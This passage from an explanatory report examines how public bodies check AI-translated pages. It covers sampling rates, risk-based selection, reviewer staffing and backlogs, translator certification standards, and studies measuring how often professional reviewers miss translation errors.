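The longer-running dispute is over job cuts among the people who are supposed to do the checking. The Translation Bureau's business plan would shed 339 employees over five years through retirements and resignations, according to The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026). The plan cites falling demand, as departments turn to free internet tools or pay for their own AI tools. A government spokesperson said the final number would depend on client demand and would include managers and administrators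 as well as translators. The translators' union, the Canadian Association of Professional Employees, replied that over 90% of federal translation is from English into French, so French speakers suffer when quality drops.

In The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator*, the union's Antoine Hersberger said that translators already face pressure to handle more text at lower quality, and that users of the self-service tool can request a human review, which adds to their workload. The minister argued in the June announcement that the tool would make government more efficient and help public servants work in both languages. Capital Current's *Federal push toward AI translation threatens French and jobs for public servants* reports that Raymond Théberge, the Commissioner of Official Languages, warned the government about bias and errors in AI but welcomed tools like GCtranslate.

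Both sides could be right about demand. When a department translates a public page itself, the Bureau loses a translation order but gains a page to review. If reviewing is quicker than translating, fewer people may be enough, but the Bureau can only know how many it needs by counting pages and measuring reading speeds.

### How much to check

The health department in the earlier example publishes 10,000 pages a month, 50 of them seriously wrong, and its reviewers find 70% of the serious errors in the pages they read. Reading every page is expensive. If the department instead checks a random 5%, or 500 pages, the sample will contain on average 2.5 of the bad pages. Reviewers will find an average of 1.75 of those, so about 48 bad pages will stay live.

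As a way of repairing pages, the sample is close to useless. As a test of the AI system it does better. Each bad page has a 5% chance of being in the sample and then a 70% chance of being found, or 3.5% altogether, so the chance that the reviewers find at least one of the 50 is

1 − (1 − 0.035)^50 ≈ 83%

In most months, the department will learn that its system makes serious errors and will have one or two examples to guide corrections.

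Even as a test, a sample of this size is poor at detecting changes in the error rate. Suppose an update to the AI system doubles the number of bad pages to 100. The reviewers would now find 3.5 on average instead of 1.75. If the department raises the alarm whenever they find three or more, it will do so in about a quarter of the months when nothing has changed, and will miss the doubling in nearly a third of the months when it has happened. Adding several months together gives a clearer signal, but the department then learns about the problem later.

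A month in which reviewers find no bad pages doesn't show that there are none. If 58 of the 10,000 pages were bad, a 5% sample would still miss all of them about one month in twenty. A manager who reports "no serious errors found in 500 pages" should add that several dozen pages with serious errors could easily be live.

### Choosing which pages to check

The department finds many more bad pages with the same work if it chooses which pages to check by risk. In the earlier breakdown by language, 500 of the 10,000 pages were in Somali, and those contained 40 of the 50 bad pages. Reading all the Somali pages takes as long as reading a random 5% of all pages, but the reviewers would find 28 bad pages instead of 1.75. But the department has to know beforehand where the errors are. If a new model translates Somali well but Vietnamese badly, reviewers who read only Somali won't notice.

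The department can choose by subject, likely number of readers and what a reader could do with a wrong answer, as well as by language. It can also use quality estimation software to choose, which predicts how good a machine translation is without a human translation to compare it with. The department sets a threshold, sends low-scoring pages to people and lets the rest go live without a check. ISO's draft has a short informative annex on the technique.

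Suppose that the software picks out the 1,000 lowest-scoring pages and that these include 30 of the 50 bad ones. Here is how the plans compare:

| What the reviewers read | Pages read | Bad pages among them | Found | Left live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 500 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 48 |
| All Somali pages | 500 | 40 | 28 | 22 |
| Lowest-scoring 10% | 1,000 | 30 | 21 | 29 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 50 | 35 | 15 |

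The scoring plan leaves 29 bad pages live. Reviewers checked nine of them and missed the errors. Nobody checked the other 20, because they scored well. Those 20 are the confident errors, and the fluent but wrong water notice would probably have been one of them.

The same threshold can send very different shares of answers to review, depending on how the model is set up. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested a similar arrangement on a different task. Eight set-ups of the language model GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions from Prime Minister's Questions in the UK parliament into 21 policy topics, and a person would hypothetically review any answer that scored below 0.99. The set-ups were about equally accurate, agreeing with human coders on 68% to 70% of the questions, but the share of answers flagged for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. For a department with 10,000 pages, that would mean reviewing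 anywhere from 90 to 4,100 pages a month.

Part of the spread comes from how the scores were extracted. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the score might come from a word before the final answer. Yorke warns that the score is not a calibrated probability of being right, so 0.99 doesn't mean that one answer in a hundred is wrong. If a translation department changed its prompt, its scores could likewise rise and empty the review queue overnight, even though the translations were no better.

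Asking several models and reviewing only their disagreements has a similar gap. In Yorke's experiment all eight set-ups gave the same answer, and a different one from the human coders, on 191 questions. Keeping only the questions on which the set-ups were unanimous raised the accuracy of the main one from 69.6% to 79.0%, so about a fifth of the unanimous answers still disagreed with the coders. (The coders aren't infallible, and a question about hospital funding could fairly go under health or the budget. There is less room for argument over "until Friday". The eight set-ups also shared one underlying model, so different models might share fewer mistakes.)

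A department can close some of this gap with rules that don't depend on the score. It might send a translator every page that contains a date, a dose, a deadline or the word "not". Such a rule would have caught the water notice and the Virginia vaccine page. It would also catch many harmless pages, perhaps most of them on a health website, so the department would have to narrow the rule by subject.

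The other protection is a random sample of the pages that scored well. In the example, a sample of 500 of those 9,000 pages would contain about one of the 20 bad pages, and the reviewers would have about a 55% chance of finding at least one. Those are poor odds for one month, but without the sample the department would learn nothing about the errors that its software doesn't detect. It would also get a false picture of its system, because every error in its records would come from pages that the software had scored poorly.

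### How soon

The deadline for review depends on how much the reviewers can read. At 300 words a page, 10,000 pages a month is 3 million words. If a reviewer checks 5,000 words a day against the source, checking them all takes 600 working days, so finishing within a month of 20 working days takes 30 reviewers.

Suppose the department has ten reviewers and receives 10,000 pages a month. In a month's 20 working days they read 1 million words, or about 3,333 pages. The other 6,667 pages, or 2 million words, would take them another 40 working days. At that rate, the backlog grows to 80 working days after two months and 480, or two years of work, after a year.

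If reviewers take pages in order of publication, a page that goes up at the end of the first month waits eight weeks for review. For a vaccination page, about 73% of the readings have happened by then, and the most that review can prevent falls from 68% to about 19%. For an emergency notice, it falls to zero. This can happen even if the reviewers are as careful as ever and the department's policy still promises that a human checks every page.

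Taking the newest pages first would work better. The ten reviewers could then check a third of each day's pages within about a day, but they would never check the rest. A queue that grows every month also leaves most pages unchecked for as long as they matter. Once the department accepts that it can read only a third of its pages, it can choose which ones to read.

A promise to check every page within 24 hours therefore depends on staffing, and anyone judging the arrangement can test it with a few numbers. Thirty reviewers are enough only if pages arrive evenly and no reviewer is ill. If 800 pages go up on one day instead of the usual 500, the reviewers can't check the extra 300 until a quieter day. A page that goes up at 6 p.m. on Friday will have been live for 63 hours when reviewers arrive at 9 a.m. on Monday, so keeping the promise also requires people to work at weekends.

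A department can also have enough reviewers in total but too few for one language. The 500 Somali pages contain 150,000 words, which is 30 days of work for one person. If only one of the department's 30 reviewers reads Somali, its Somali reviews fall ten days further behind every month. Its Spanish reviewers may have time to spare, so the average delay across all languages could still be very short.

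A cheaper way to meet the target is to have everyone read faster. Ten reviewers at 15,000 words a day would nominally clear all 10,000 pages. Hersberger's complaint about volume concerns this kind of pressure. The backlog disappears from the records, but if hurried reviewers find 30% of the serious errors instead of 70%, then 35 of the 50 bad pages, all marked as reviewed, stay live each month instead of 15.

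The remaining option is to publish less. Suppose that half of the 10,000 pages meet one of the triggers in the US rule. Reviewing those 5,000 pages in a month takes 15 reviewers, not counting any sampling of the other half. With ten reviewers, the department can get through about 3,333. As the civil rights office reads the rule, the other 1,667 have to wait unless there is an emergency, so the department must hire five more reviewers, pay an agency, or decide which pages its readers can do without.

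## Choosing who is qualified to review

If the health department looks for five more reviewers, it will hear from certified agencies, certified translators and perhaps a sworn translator. These titles mean different things, and a person can hold one without ever having checked a machine translation.

### Three things called certification

ISO writes standards, and outside auditors judge whether a company follows them and can be certified. Under ISO 17100, a translation company must document how it selects people, keep evidence that its translators, revisers and reviewers are competent, and record how they maintain that competence. An auditor can check those records but doesn't test how many errors a reviser finds in a text. The certificate is therefore evidence that the company has a method for choosing people, but only weak evidence that the person reviewing the department's page is competent.

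It may not cover the department's work at all, since ISO 17100 excludes raw machine translation plus post-editing. An agency could truthfully advertise that certificate while correcting AI pages by a process that no auditor has looked at. For this work the department should ask about ISO 18587. (The boundary is thinner than it looks. Under a note in ISO 17100, a translator who uses a machine's suggestion inside translation software isn't post-editing, so the same machine-made sentence can fall on either side depending on how it reaches her screen.)

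Professional bodies certify individuals, usually by examination. The best known in English-speaking countries are the American Translators Association (ATA), Australia's accreditation authority NAATI and the Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL) in the UK. ATA examines one direction of one language pair at a time, so a translator certified from Spanish into English has not shown that she can translate English into Spanish, the direction needed for the water notice. Passing means she once translated some test passages well enough to satisfy the graders. It doesn't show that she knows anything about vaccines or is good at finding other people's mistakes. NAATI's test for certified translators is closer to the department's task because it has included revising translations as well as producing them.

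Sworn translators are appointed by the state, for example by the courts in Germany and the foreign ministry in Spain. The UK has no such system. Public offices accept a sworn translator's signed translation as official. How far the status is evidence of skill depends on what the country required before appointing the translator.

In the United States, a "certified translation" is usually a translation with a signed statement that it is accurate. The signer doesn't need to have passed any examination, so a supplier who promises certified translations may be promising only that someone will sign the statement.

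### Diplomas, years and demonstrated skill

ISO 17100 accepts any one of three kinds of evidence that someone can translate: a degree in translation, a degree in another subject plus two years of full-time translating, or five years of full-time translating. The translator must also have six competences, including research skills and an understanding of the subject. A reviser needs all this plus experience of translating or revising in the same field, so ten years of translating contracts wouldn't qualify someone to revise a page on vaccine side effects. The monolingual reviewer must be a subject specialist, but the clause on reviewers doesn't mention translation skills, so the water engineer would qualify.

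For post-editors, ISO (2017) sets out competences, qualifications and "professionalism" under separate headings. A member of Japan's national committee for both standards, 森口 (Moriguchi, 2017), in *ISO17100 と ISO/DIS 18587.2 の要求事項の比較とポストエディット現場への影響*, compared a late draft of that edition with ISO 17100. The six competences were almost word for word the same, and so were the years of experience, except that post-editing counted alongside translating. The reasoning was that full post-editing should match human translation and therefore needs the same skills. The heading on professionalism added five further demands:

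- general knowledge of machine translation and the typical errors it makes
- general knowledge of translation memories and other translation tools
- the ability to judge whether a given output is worth post-editing at all
- the ability to follow instructions
- the ability to concentrate on specified errors and correct them as prescribed

Moriguchi saw a practical problem in this list, which was that there were too few places where a translator could learn these things.

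The 2026 draft keeps sections on post-editors' qualifications and competences and has one on continuing professional development, according to its table of contents (DIN, 2026). Crossley reports that the revision reinforces the point that only qualified post-editors should do the work. She expected publication in October 2026, but the draft was still open for comment in November, so a department writing a contract at the end of 2026 should cite the 2017 edition.

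Legal translation has its own standard, ISO 20771 (2020), with more routes to qualification. Prieto Ramos and Guzmán (2024) describe and criticise these routes in *The impact of specialised translator training and professional experience on legal translation*. A law graduate needs three years of legal translation experience, as does a translation graduate with a postgraduate degree in law. A translation graduate without one needs five years, the same as a graduate in any other field, even if her translation degree specialised in law.

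The American health rule instead defines a qualified translator by ability and conduct. The definition, in eCFR's *§ 92.4 Definitions*, requires "demonstrated proficiency" in writing and understanding both languages. The translator must be able to translate accurately and impartially, with any specialised vocabulary and without changing, omitting or adding anything, and must follow accepted professional ethics, including confidentiality. The definition doesn't mention a diploma or a number of years. ATA's *Call to Action Language Access in Health Care* (2022) supported including the definition when the government proposed it.

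| Rule | Ways to qualify | Further demands |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 17100, translator | Translation degree; or other degree + 2 years; or 5 years | Six competences |
| ISO 17100, reviser | The same | The same, plus experience in the subject |
| ISO 17100, monolingual reviewer | Qualification or experience in the subject | None in translation |
| ISO 18587, post-editor (late draft of the 2017 edition) | As for a translator, with post-editing also counting | Six competences, plus the five under "professionalism" |
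| ISO 20771, legal translator | Law degree + 3 years; translation degree + postgraduate law degree + 3 years; any degree + 5 years; certification as a legal translator by a recognised professional body + 3 years; or state authorisation, with no minimum experience | |
| US health rule, qualified translator | Demonstrated proficiency in both written languages | Accuracy, impartiality, professional ethics |

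The HHS Office for Civil Rights warned in its 2024 letter that an employee's own claim to be proficient isn't enough. This matters because hospitals have many bilingual employees and few translators. The rule's category of "qualified bilingual/multilingual staff" covers people who have shown their employer that they can speak to patients directly in another language. A nurse can meet that test without writing the language well, and meeting it doesn't make her a qualified translator.

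The rule defines machine translation as automated translation without the assistance or review of a qualified human translator. If the nurse, who is not a qualified translator, approves an AI-translated page, it is still a machine translation in law, however carefully she read it. The same applies to the later check that the letter allows in an emergency.

### Forty-four translators and twelve errors

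Experiments can test whether any of these backgrounds makes someone better at finding errors. Between late 2022 and mid-2023, Prieto Ramos and Guzmán, at the University of Geneva, had 44 translators revise the same Spanish translation of an English text. All 44 worked for international organisations, EU institutions or both, as staff or freelancers.

The text was a 494-word excerpt from a real report by a small common-law country on civil and criminal procedure in intellectual property cases, and a human had translated it badly. After trial runs with four other translators, the researchers settled on twelve errors that a reviser had to correct. Nine were legal errors. For example, the translation used "magistrado", which suggests a more senior judge, for "magistrate", and "reclamación", the word for a customer's complaint, for a criminal complaint. Two of the other three were punctuation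 mistakes.

The researchers told participants to correct errors and leave style alone. They suggested about 75 minutes but set no limit, and they let participants look things up. They didn't reveal whether a human or a machine had produced the translation. They then counted how many of the twelve errors each participant corrected, how many unnecessary changes they made, and how many new errors they introduced.

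The study grouped participants by education and by whether they had at least three years of experience in legal translation. The more experienced participants averaged 12.6 years and the less experienced 0.8.

| Background | Legal translation experience | People | Errors corrected, of 12 | Legal errors corrected, of 9 | Errors left, including new ones | Unnecessary changes | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
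| Translation degree with legal training | 3+ years | 10 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 15.0 | 82 |
| | under 3 | 5 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 11.6 | 75 |
| Law degree | 3+ years | 10 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 18.2 | 99.5 |
| | under 3 | 2 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 100 |
| Translation degree, no legal training | 3+ years | 5 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 72 |
| | under 3 | 5 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 72 |
| Neither | 3+ years | 5 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 9.8 | 83 |
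| | under 3 | 2 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 49 |

Translators with legal training left the fewest errors and took less time than the lawyers. Experience helped in every group, but less than training did. It helped most where training was missing, but the experienced people with neither kind of training still corrected only half of the errors. The differences came almost entirely from the legal errors, because nearly everyone missed or tolerated at least one punctuation mistake.

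More than half of the experienced lawyers' changes were unnecessary. These lawyers also introduced six of the eleven new legal errors in the experiment, some by adjusting terms to fit their own country's legal system. New errors were rare overall, however, and 30 of the 44 participants introduced none.

The weakest revisers also tended to miss that anything was wrong. Of the seven people with neither kind of training, only one caught the serious errors "magistrado" and "reclamación". As a group they rated the translation mostly acceptable, while the legally trained translators rated it between bad and borderline. One participant, who thought it seemed to be "the work of a specialised translator", spent 85 minutes on the text, corrected four of the twelve errors and came last. A manager who asks reviewers whether the AI output is good may therefore get the most reassuring answers from the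 people least able to judge it.

The health department's earlier sums assumed that reviewers find 70% of serious errors. The best group in Geneva corrected 71% of the twelve, and all 44 participants together averaged 63%. With reviewers like the experienced group that had neither training, who managed 50%, the department would leave 25 of its 50 bad pages live each month instead of 15, even if they read every page. (The comparison is loose, since several of the twelve errors were minor.)

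The times are more worrying. At 494 words in 82 minutes, the best group would get through about 2,900 words in an eight-hour day, but the department counted on 5,000. At the Geneva speed, the department would need 52 reviewers, not 30, to check all its pages. Health pages are probably easier than legal reports, and the participants also had to classify every error by type and severity, which must have slowed them down. But the department should time its own reviewers before it promises a deadline.

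The experiment used one text in one language pair, and two of its eight groups had only two members. Translators with less specialisation or experience were also less willing to take part, so those who did may have been better than average. The researchers excluded three further participants who rushed and corrected very little. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of competence, but an organisation with a backlog can't exclude its rushed reviewers, so its detection rate will include theirs.

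Prieto Ramos and Guzmán describe two earlier studies with differing results. In Orlando's 2017 study, 15 translation graduates without legal training translated a European arrest warrant into Italian better than 15 law graduates without translation training. Pontrandolfo's study, from the same year, compared three groups of five revisers. Experienced lawyer-linguists from the EU's Court of Justice did best, followed by experienced translators without legal training, then legally trained translators with less experience. This second result suggests that experience matters more than training, but experience varied so much between and within the groups that the effects of the two are hard to separate.

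The comparison most awkward for ISO 20771 is between two groups of five translators. Those with legal training but under three years' experience corrected eight errors out of twelve, yet without a postgraduate law degree they would need five years' experience to qualify. Experienced translators without legal training corrected six, and the standard accepts them after the same five years. Prieto Ramos and Guzmán call the rules "considerably arbitrary". They quote the standard's project leader, Popiołek, who maintains that it defines the options in a "consistent, clear and objective way". This defence has some merit, since an auditor can check a law degree certificate but would have trouble judging how much law a translation course taught. A test of ten people revising one text is too small to settle what an international standard should require, but it is more evidence than Prieto Ramos and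 Guzmán found for the existing rule.

The participants were revising a human translation, so applying the results to post-editors is an inference. The researchers had considered an exercise that mixed revision and post-editing, but decided against it because of technical difficulties. About two thirds of the participants suspected that a machine had produced the text, so the task can't have felt very different from post-editing. A current language model would probably make far fewer than twelve errors in 494 words, and a reviewer who sees only one error in 200 pages may stop looking for errors.

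### The first pair of eyes or the second

Balbo reports a debate over whether post-editing counts as revision or as a first translation. Whether the town needs another person to check its translator's work on the water notice depends on the answer. The case for calling it revision is that the post-editor, like a reviser, compares the whole text with the source and didn't write the sentences, so she isn't blind to their faults as an author might be. Paying another person would also use up much of the money and time that the machine saved.

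By contrast, Lesznyák (2026) argues in *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I* that revising and post-editing start from different texts. A reviser gets a translation that its translator has checked and considers finished, while a post-editor gets a first draft. Lesznyák cites Do Carmo and Moorkens, who think people have undervalued post-editing because they treat it as mere revising. They regard it as writing a text with a machine's help. On that view, the post-editor is an author, and nobody has checked the sentences she rewrote.

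The 2017 post-editing standard didn't require a second person to check the work. Moriguchi explains that the draft required the provider to check quality but let it choose who would do so and how, partly because clients expect post-editing to be cheap and quick. The draft aimed for the quality of a translation before revision, so he concluded that a client should expect the result to be no better than work done under ISO 17100, and possibly worse. The 2026 draft has a clause on revision directly after the one on post-editing, which suggests that its drafters see them as separate steps, although a heading doesn't make revision compulsory. Balbo reports that some people want to merge the two standards because the working methods have become so hard to tell apart. According to ISO, a working group has prepared a draft of the new ISO 17100.

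In the Geneva figures, participants introduced 18 new errors in total, or about 0.4 each, but missed an average of about 4.5 existing ones. A second reviser would therefore be useful mainly for finding errors the first one missed, whatever the standard calls the first one's work.

For delayed review, the choice also depends on what else the second reviser could read. The department's ten reviewers can read 3,333 pages a month once, or half as many twice. If each reading independently finds 70% of the serious errors, two readings find 91%. If 0.5% of pages are bad, spread evenly, reading 3,333 pages once finds about 12 bad pages and reading 1,667 pages twice finds about 8, so reading more pages once is better.

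The answer changes when the errors are concentrated. One reading of the 500 Somali pages leaves 12 of the 40 bad ones live, and a second finds about 8 of those. The same effort spent on 500 pages in other languages would find, on average, fewer than one. A second reading of the Somali pages is therefore worth about twenty times as much as a first reading of the rest. (Two reviewers with the same gaps in their knowledge will miss the same errors, as nearly all of the untrained group in Geneva did with "magistrado", so the second should have a different background from the first.)

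### Languages with few translators

The department has one person who reads Somali. It needs two according to the calculation, and either might not qualify under the ISO routes. Balbo reports criticism that ISO 17100's requirements are Eurocentric and don't represent languages with few resources. A translation degree is a realistic requirement for Spanish or German, but for many languages no university nearby offers one. The routes through experience require years of full-time translating, which few people can accumulate in a language where the work is an occasional leaflet.

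One reply is that the five-year route exists for people without degrees, but it helps an established freelancer, not a Somali-speaking pharmacist who translates on Saturdays. A stronger reply is that lowering the requirements doesn't make anyone better at finding errors, and the Geneva participants without relevant training missed half of them. Readers of Somali already get the worst machine translations in the example, and giving them the least qualified reviewers too would widen the gap. But if the department insists on credentials that almost nobody has, it will have no Somali reviewer, which is worse than having one who finds half the errors.

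Balbo sees a need to discuss adapting the requirements to both kinds of language. The task force preparing the revision has collected almost 200 responses to a worldwide survey.

The American definition is easier to apply here because a candidate can demonstrate her skill without a degree. The department could give the pharmacist a page with known errors and count how many she corrects, much as the researchers did in Geneva. But one page is too short a test. If it contains twelve errors and the pass mark is eight, someone who finds half of all errors in the long run would pass about 19% of the time, and someone who finds 70% would fail about 28% of the time. With three such pages and a pass mark of 22 out of 36, those figures fall to about 12% and 9%. To prepare the test, the department needs at least one person whose Somali it already trusts, and it might have to borrow her from another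 city or a university.

### What a translation credential leaves out

All of these rules were written for people who produce or check translations. Someone who oversees a live system must also be able to take a wrong page down. Under ISO 17100, the reviser works before delivery, when there is nothing yet to withdraw, so she doesn't need that power. An agency's reviser normally sends a corrected file back to the client. If she finds the mistake in the water notice on Tuesday and the town's web team uploads corrected files on Fridays, the wrong notice stays online until Friday, however qualified she is. Baum and Laux count someone as an overseer only if she is in a position to intervene. For a web page, that means she needs a login or the phone number of someone who has one and will answer.

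The reviewer also needs to know how this particular system goes wrong. ISO 18587 comes closest to covering this, since it requires knowledge of typical machine errors. Slator's *Post-Editing Machine Translation Research 2022* describes a model by Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra that goes further and includes training and evaluating translation systems among the post-editor's skills. However, the 2026 draft of the standard does not cover the nature and functioning of the systems, according to *BS ISO 18587*, a page by the British standards body BSI.

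Knowledge of typical errors also goes out of date. Lesznyák observes that light post-editing no longer served a purpose once neural systems began to produce fluent, comprehensible text. A reviewer trained on clumsy output may still be looking for clumsy sentences. No examination could have taught the town's translator that the town's AI system confuses "until" with "from", or that the supplier replaced the model last week. She can learn these things only from the town, and only if somebody there records past errors and tells her about updates.

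Two skills in the 2017 list, following instructions and concentrating on specified errors, could even get in an overseer's way. They suit a post-editor whom a client pays to fix only terminology. Moriguchi takes them to include knowing how to keep as much of the machine's wording as possible. But an overseer who is told to fix terminology and notices a wrong dose has to go beyond those instructions.

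The credentials don't make her independent of the publisher either. ISO requires the reviser to be someone other than the translator, but any human meets that condition when a machine did the translating, including the person who decided to publish the page. The American rule requires a translator to translate impartially but doesn't address whom she reports to. Virginia's health department at first defended its mistranslated vaccine page. A reviewer whose manager has just published something has a motive to treat a serious error as a question of style.

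An outside reviewer may find it easier to say the page is wrong, but she may also want the next contract, and she is less likely to have the login needed to change the page. A staff translator can change it within minutes but works for the people who published it. The town could address this by letting its translator take a page down on her own judgment and having someone other than the publisher decide when it goes back up.

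## Checking a live translation and knowing whether the check works

Suppose the town has given its translator a login, and at nine on Tuesday morning she sits down to check the water notice. She has to find any errors on the page and leave enough of a record for someone to work out later how often she finds them.

### Doing the check

She starts by saving the Spanish notice exactly as readers have seen it, along with the English text that the AI system translated, because either can change while she works. If a colleague updated the English at eight o'clock to say "until Saturday", comparing Monday's Spanish with Tuesday's English would show an error that the AI system never made. Meta's translation of the Karnataka chief minister's post first said that he was dead. By Friday it had a different error, so a reviewer who opened it only then would not have known what earlier readers had seen.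 She should also note which version of the AI system produced the text and where else the text went, since a text message or a PDF won't change when the web page does.

She then compares the two texts segment by segment, usually one sentence at a time, including the sentences that look fine. She records the type and severity of each error. ISO 5060, published in 2024, gives guidance on evaluating translations this way. Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality* lists the standard's seven main categories of error: wrong meaning (accuracy), broken language rules (linguistic conventions), wrong terms, failure to follow local formats for things like dates, poor fit for the readers, style problems and layout problems. Each error is also rated minor, major or critical. The categories draw on Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the scheme that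 most translation researchers now use.

ATC's *What is ISO 5060 2024*, a guide from a British association of translation companies, says that only departures from the agreed specification count as errors. If the translator would just have chosen a different word, she leaves the text alone. The provider and the client agree on what makes an error "critical". For public notices, the town might define it as anything that could lead a reader to endanger someone's health, miss a deadline or lose a right. It should settle this before an embarrassing case comes up.

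Next she decides whether to leave the page, correct it or withdraw it. ISO 5060 doesn't settle this, because it prescribes no corrective action, according to ISO's summary. A reasonable rule is to leave minor errors or fix them in batches, correct major ones the same day, and withdraw a page with a critical error unless the right wording can go up within minutes.

The record should include the reviewer's name, the version she checked, when she started and finished, each error with the old and new wording, and when the live page changed. It should also include the kind of check she did. Fidalgo, in *A Text-Linguistic Approach to Translation Standards*, notes that Portuguese uses "revisão" for both revision against the source and monolingual review. "Reviewed" in an English log is similarly ambiguous, because it doesn't show whether the reviewer opened the source. Pages with no errors need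 an entry too, because nobody can calculate an error rate without them.

### Scoring one passage

Here is a longer version of the notice:

> Do not drink the tap water until Friday. Boil water for one minute before brushing your teeth with it. Free bottled water is available at the town hall from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. Call 555-0142 with any questions.

And the AI system's Spanish:

> No beba agua del grifo a partir del viernes. Hierva el agua durante un minuto antes de cepillarse sus dientes con ella. Hay agua embotellada disponible en el ayuntamiento de 8:00 a 18:00. Llame al 555-0142 si tiene alguna pregunta.

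The translator finds three errors. She scores them with the weights in *LQM* (2026), an MQM-based scheme for judging machine translation.

| Error | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a partir del viernes" (from Friday on) for "until Friday" | Accuracy | Critical | 25 |
| "Free" is missing, so a family short of money may not come | Accuracy | Major | 5 |
| "sus dientes" where Spanish normally has "los dientes" | Linguistic conventions | Minor | 1 |

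The score depends on the length of the translation:

score = 100 × (1 − penalty points / words in the translation), with a minimum of 0

The passage has 31 points in 40 words, so it scores 22.5 out of 100.

That number is hard to interpret without knowing the scoring scheme. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives 10 points as MQM's suggested weight for a critical error. With that weight for the wrong date, the same passage scores 60. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) dropped the critical level because its definition depends on context and raters would find it hard to distinguish from "major". If the wrong date counts as a second major error instead, the passage scores 72.5. LETRINT's *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics*, written for legal translation in international institutions, also uses a different denominator, counting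 penalty points per 1,000 words of the source.

Length matters even more. If these 40 words were part of a 2,000-word page with no other errors, the page would score 98.5 with the instruction to drink the water still on it. One critical error also deducts as many points as 25 clumsy possessives, although only the critical error could make someone ill. The score is useful for comparing two AI systems, or the same system in March and April, but the translator should decide what to do with a live page based on its worst error.

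### How much professionals miss

All this assumes that she notices the errors. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested how often professionals do. In the study, 24 translators post-edited machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch, about 8,700 source words each. The researchers had inserted 13 critical errors into the machine translations. Six translators worked on plain text. The other 18 saw highlights on words that might be wrong, based on one of three sources: other professionals' edits, quality estimation software, or the translation model's own uncertainty.

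| Planted error | Corrected without highlights | Corrected with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Something added | 100% | 50–100% |
| Title translated too literally | 83% | 100% |
| Verb given the opposite meaning | 67% | 67–83% |
| Negation removed | 50% | 33–50% |
| Two numbers swapped | 17% | 33–67% |
| Wrong acronym (four cases) | 0–17% | 17–58% |
| All 13 errors | 44% | 60–63% |

The figures for single errors are rough, since 17% is one person out of six. The totals are more reliable, and they are low. The highlights based on the model's uncertainty covered all 13 errors, yet the translators who saw them still left 40% of the errors in place. Those highlights also covered between a sixth and a fifth of all the text, so most of what they marked was harmless. One translator called the highlights "more of an eye distraction", and most said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they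 would otherwise have missed. The results for the planted errors suggest that the highlights did help, so a reviewer's own account of how she checks is weak evidence.

Planted errors may also make the highlights look more useful than they are. In a random sample of 148 segments, other translators counted 55 major errors in the raw Italian and 39 in the raw Dutch. Post-editors without highlights reduced these to an average of 19 and 24. Those with the uncertainty highlights left 42 in Italian, which is much worse, and 18 in Dutch, which is somewhat better. A department that buys highlighting software based on a planted-error test should also count the ordinary errors.

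In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), professional translators marked errors in English-to-German translations without correcting them. Some segments contained planted nonsense that should have been easy to spot, similar to "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never." Translators working unaided marked 56% of the nonsense. Those who could see errors already marked by an AI system caught 71%, even though the AI's marks had deliberately been kept off the nonsense.

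Yet when the same translators gave overall scores unaided, they scored the damaged version below the intact one 86% of the time, so many of them evidently sensed a problem that they didn't mark. A detection rate therefore needs a definition of detection. For a live page, only a correction counts, because readers don't benefit when a reviewer senses a problem but doesn't fix it.

A second reading can find many errors that the first one missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had 18 professional translators mark errors in news translations and then review a set of existing marks. The translators added 30% more errors in Chinese–English and 41% more in English–German when they reviewed their own marks, and 59% and 55% more when they reviewed a colleague's. They also deleted some marks. When the two readers were different people, the first had found only about 56%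 to 59% of the errors in the final set. Some of the additions may have been quibbles, but separate groups of raters agreed with each other more after the second readings, which suggests that most were real.

Software scores may be a poor measure of how much post-editing improves a translation. When Sarti and colleagues scored their medical texts with a program, the scores showed no improvement from post-editing, while human raters saw a large one. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) reports that post-editing barely improved the software scores of specialised translations, but those scores may understate the improvement.

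The health department had counted on reviewers catching 70% of the bad pages. These experiments, like the one in Geneva, suggest planning for something closer to half. At 44%, reviewers who read all 10,000 pages would leave 28 of the 50 bad ones live. The department might do better, since the translators in *QE4PE* weren't medical specialists and had no glossary to consult, and four of the 13 errors were acronyms.

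### Why a wrong sentence gets past a good reader

The errors that translators caught most often in *QE4PE* looked odd on the page, like the over-literal title. A swapped number or a wrong acronym reads as smoothly as the right one. *The impact of translation competence on error recognition of neural MT* (Schaeffer, 2022) used eye-tracking to compare 30 EU staff translators with 30 students as they corrected sentences from the EU's own translation system. Both groups looked longer at a wrong word the first time their eyes landed on it, regardless of competence. Noticing seems to begin as a reflex to something unexpected, before any deliberate comparison. "A partir del viernes" is a normal phrase in Spanish, so it doesn't trigger the reflex, and the translator will catch the error only if she deliberately checks it against the English.

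By then the machine's version may already have shaped what she expects. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of video descriptions for blind viewers, cites earlier translation research showing that editors tend to accept flawed machine text or make small fixes when they should rewrite it. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, translators who started from worse machine output also finished with worse texts. Anchoring could explain this, but so could having more to fix. A second group, made up of language technology experts, didn't show the pattern with the weakest system.

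Riley and colleagues tested anchoring more directly by marking correct words as major errors and checking whether the next reader removed the marks. On average, readers left 13% of the false marks in place in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. Most professionals resist a confident wrong answer, but one reader left 79% of the false marks, so a low average doesn't rule out a reviewer who accepts most of them.

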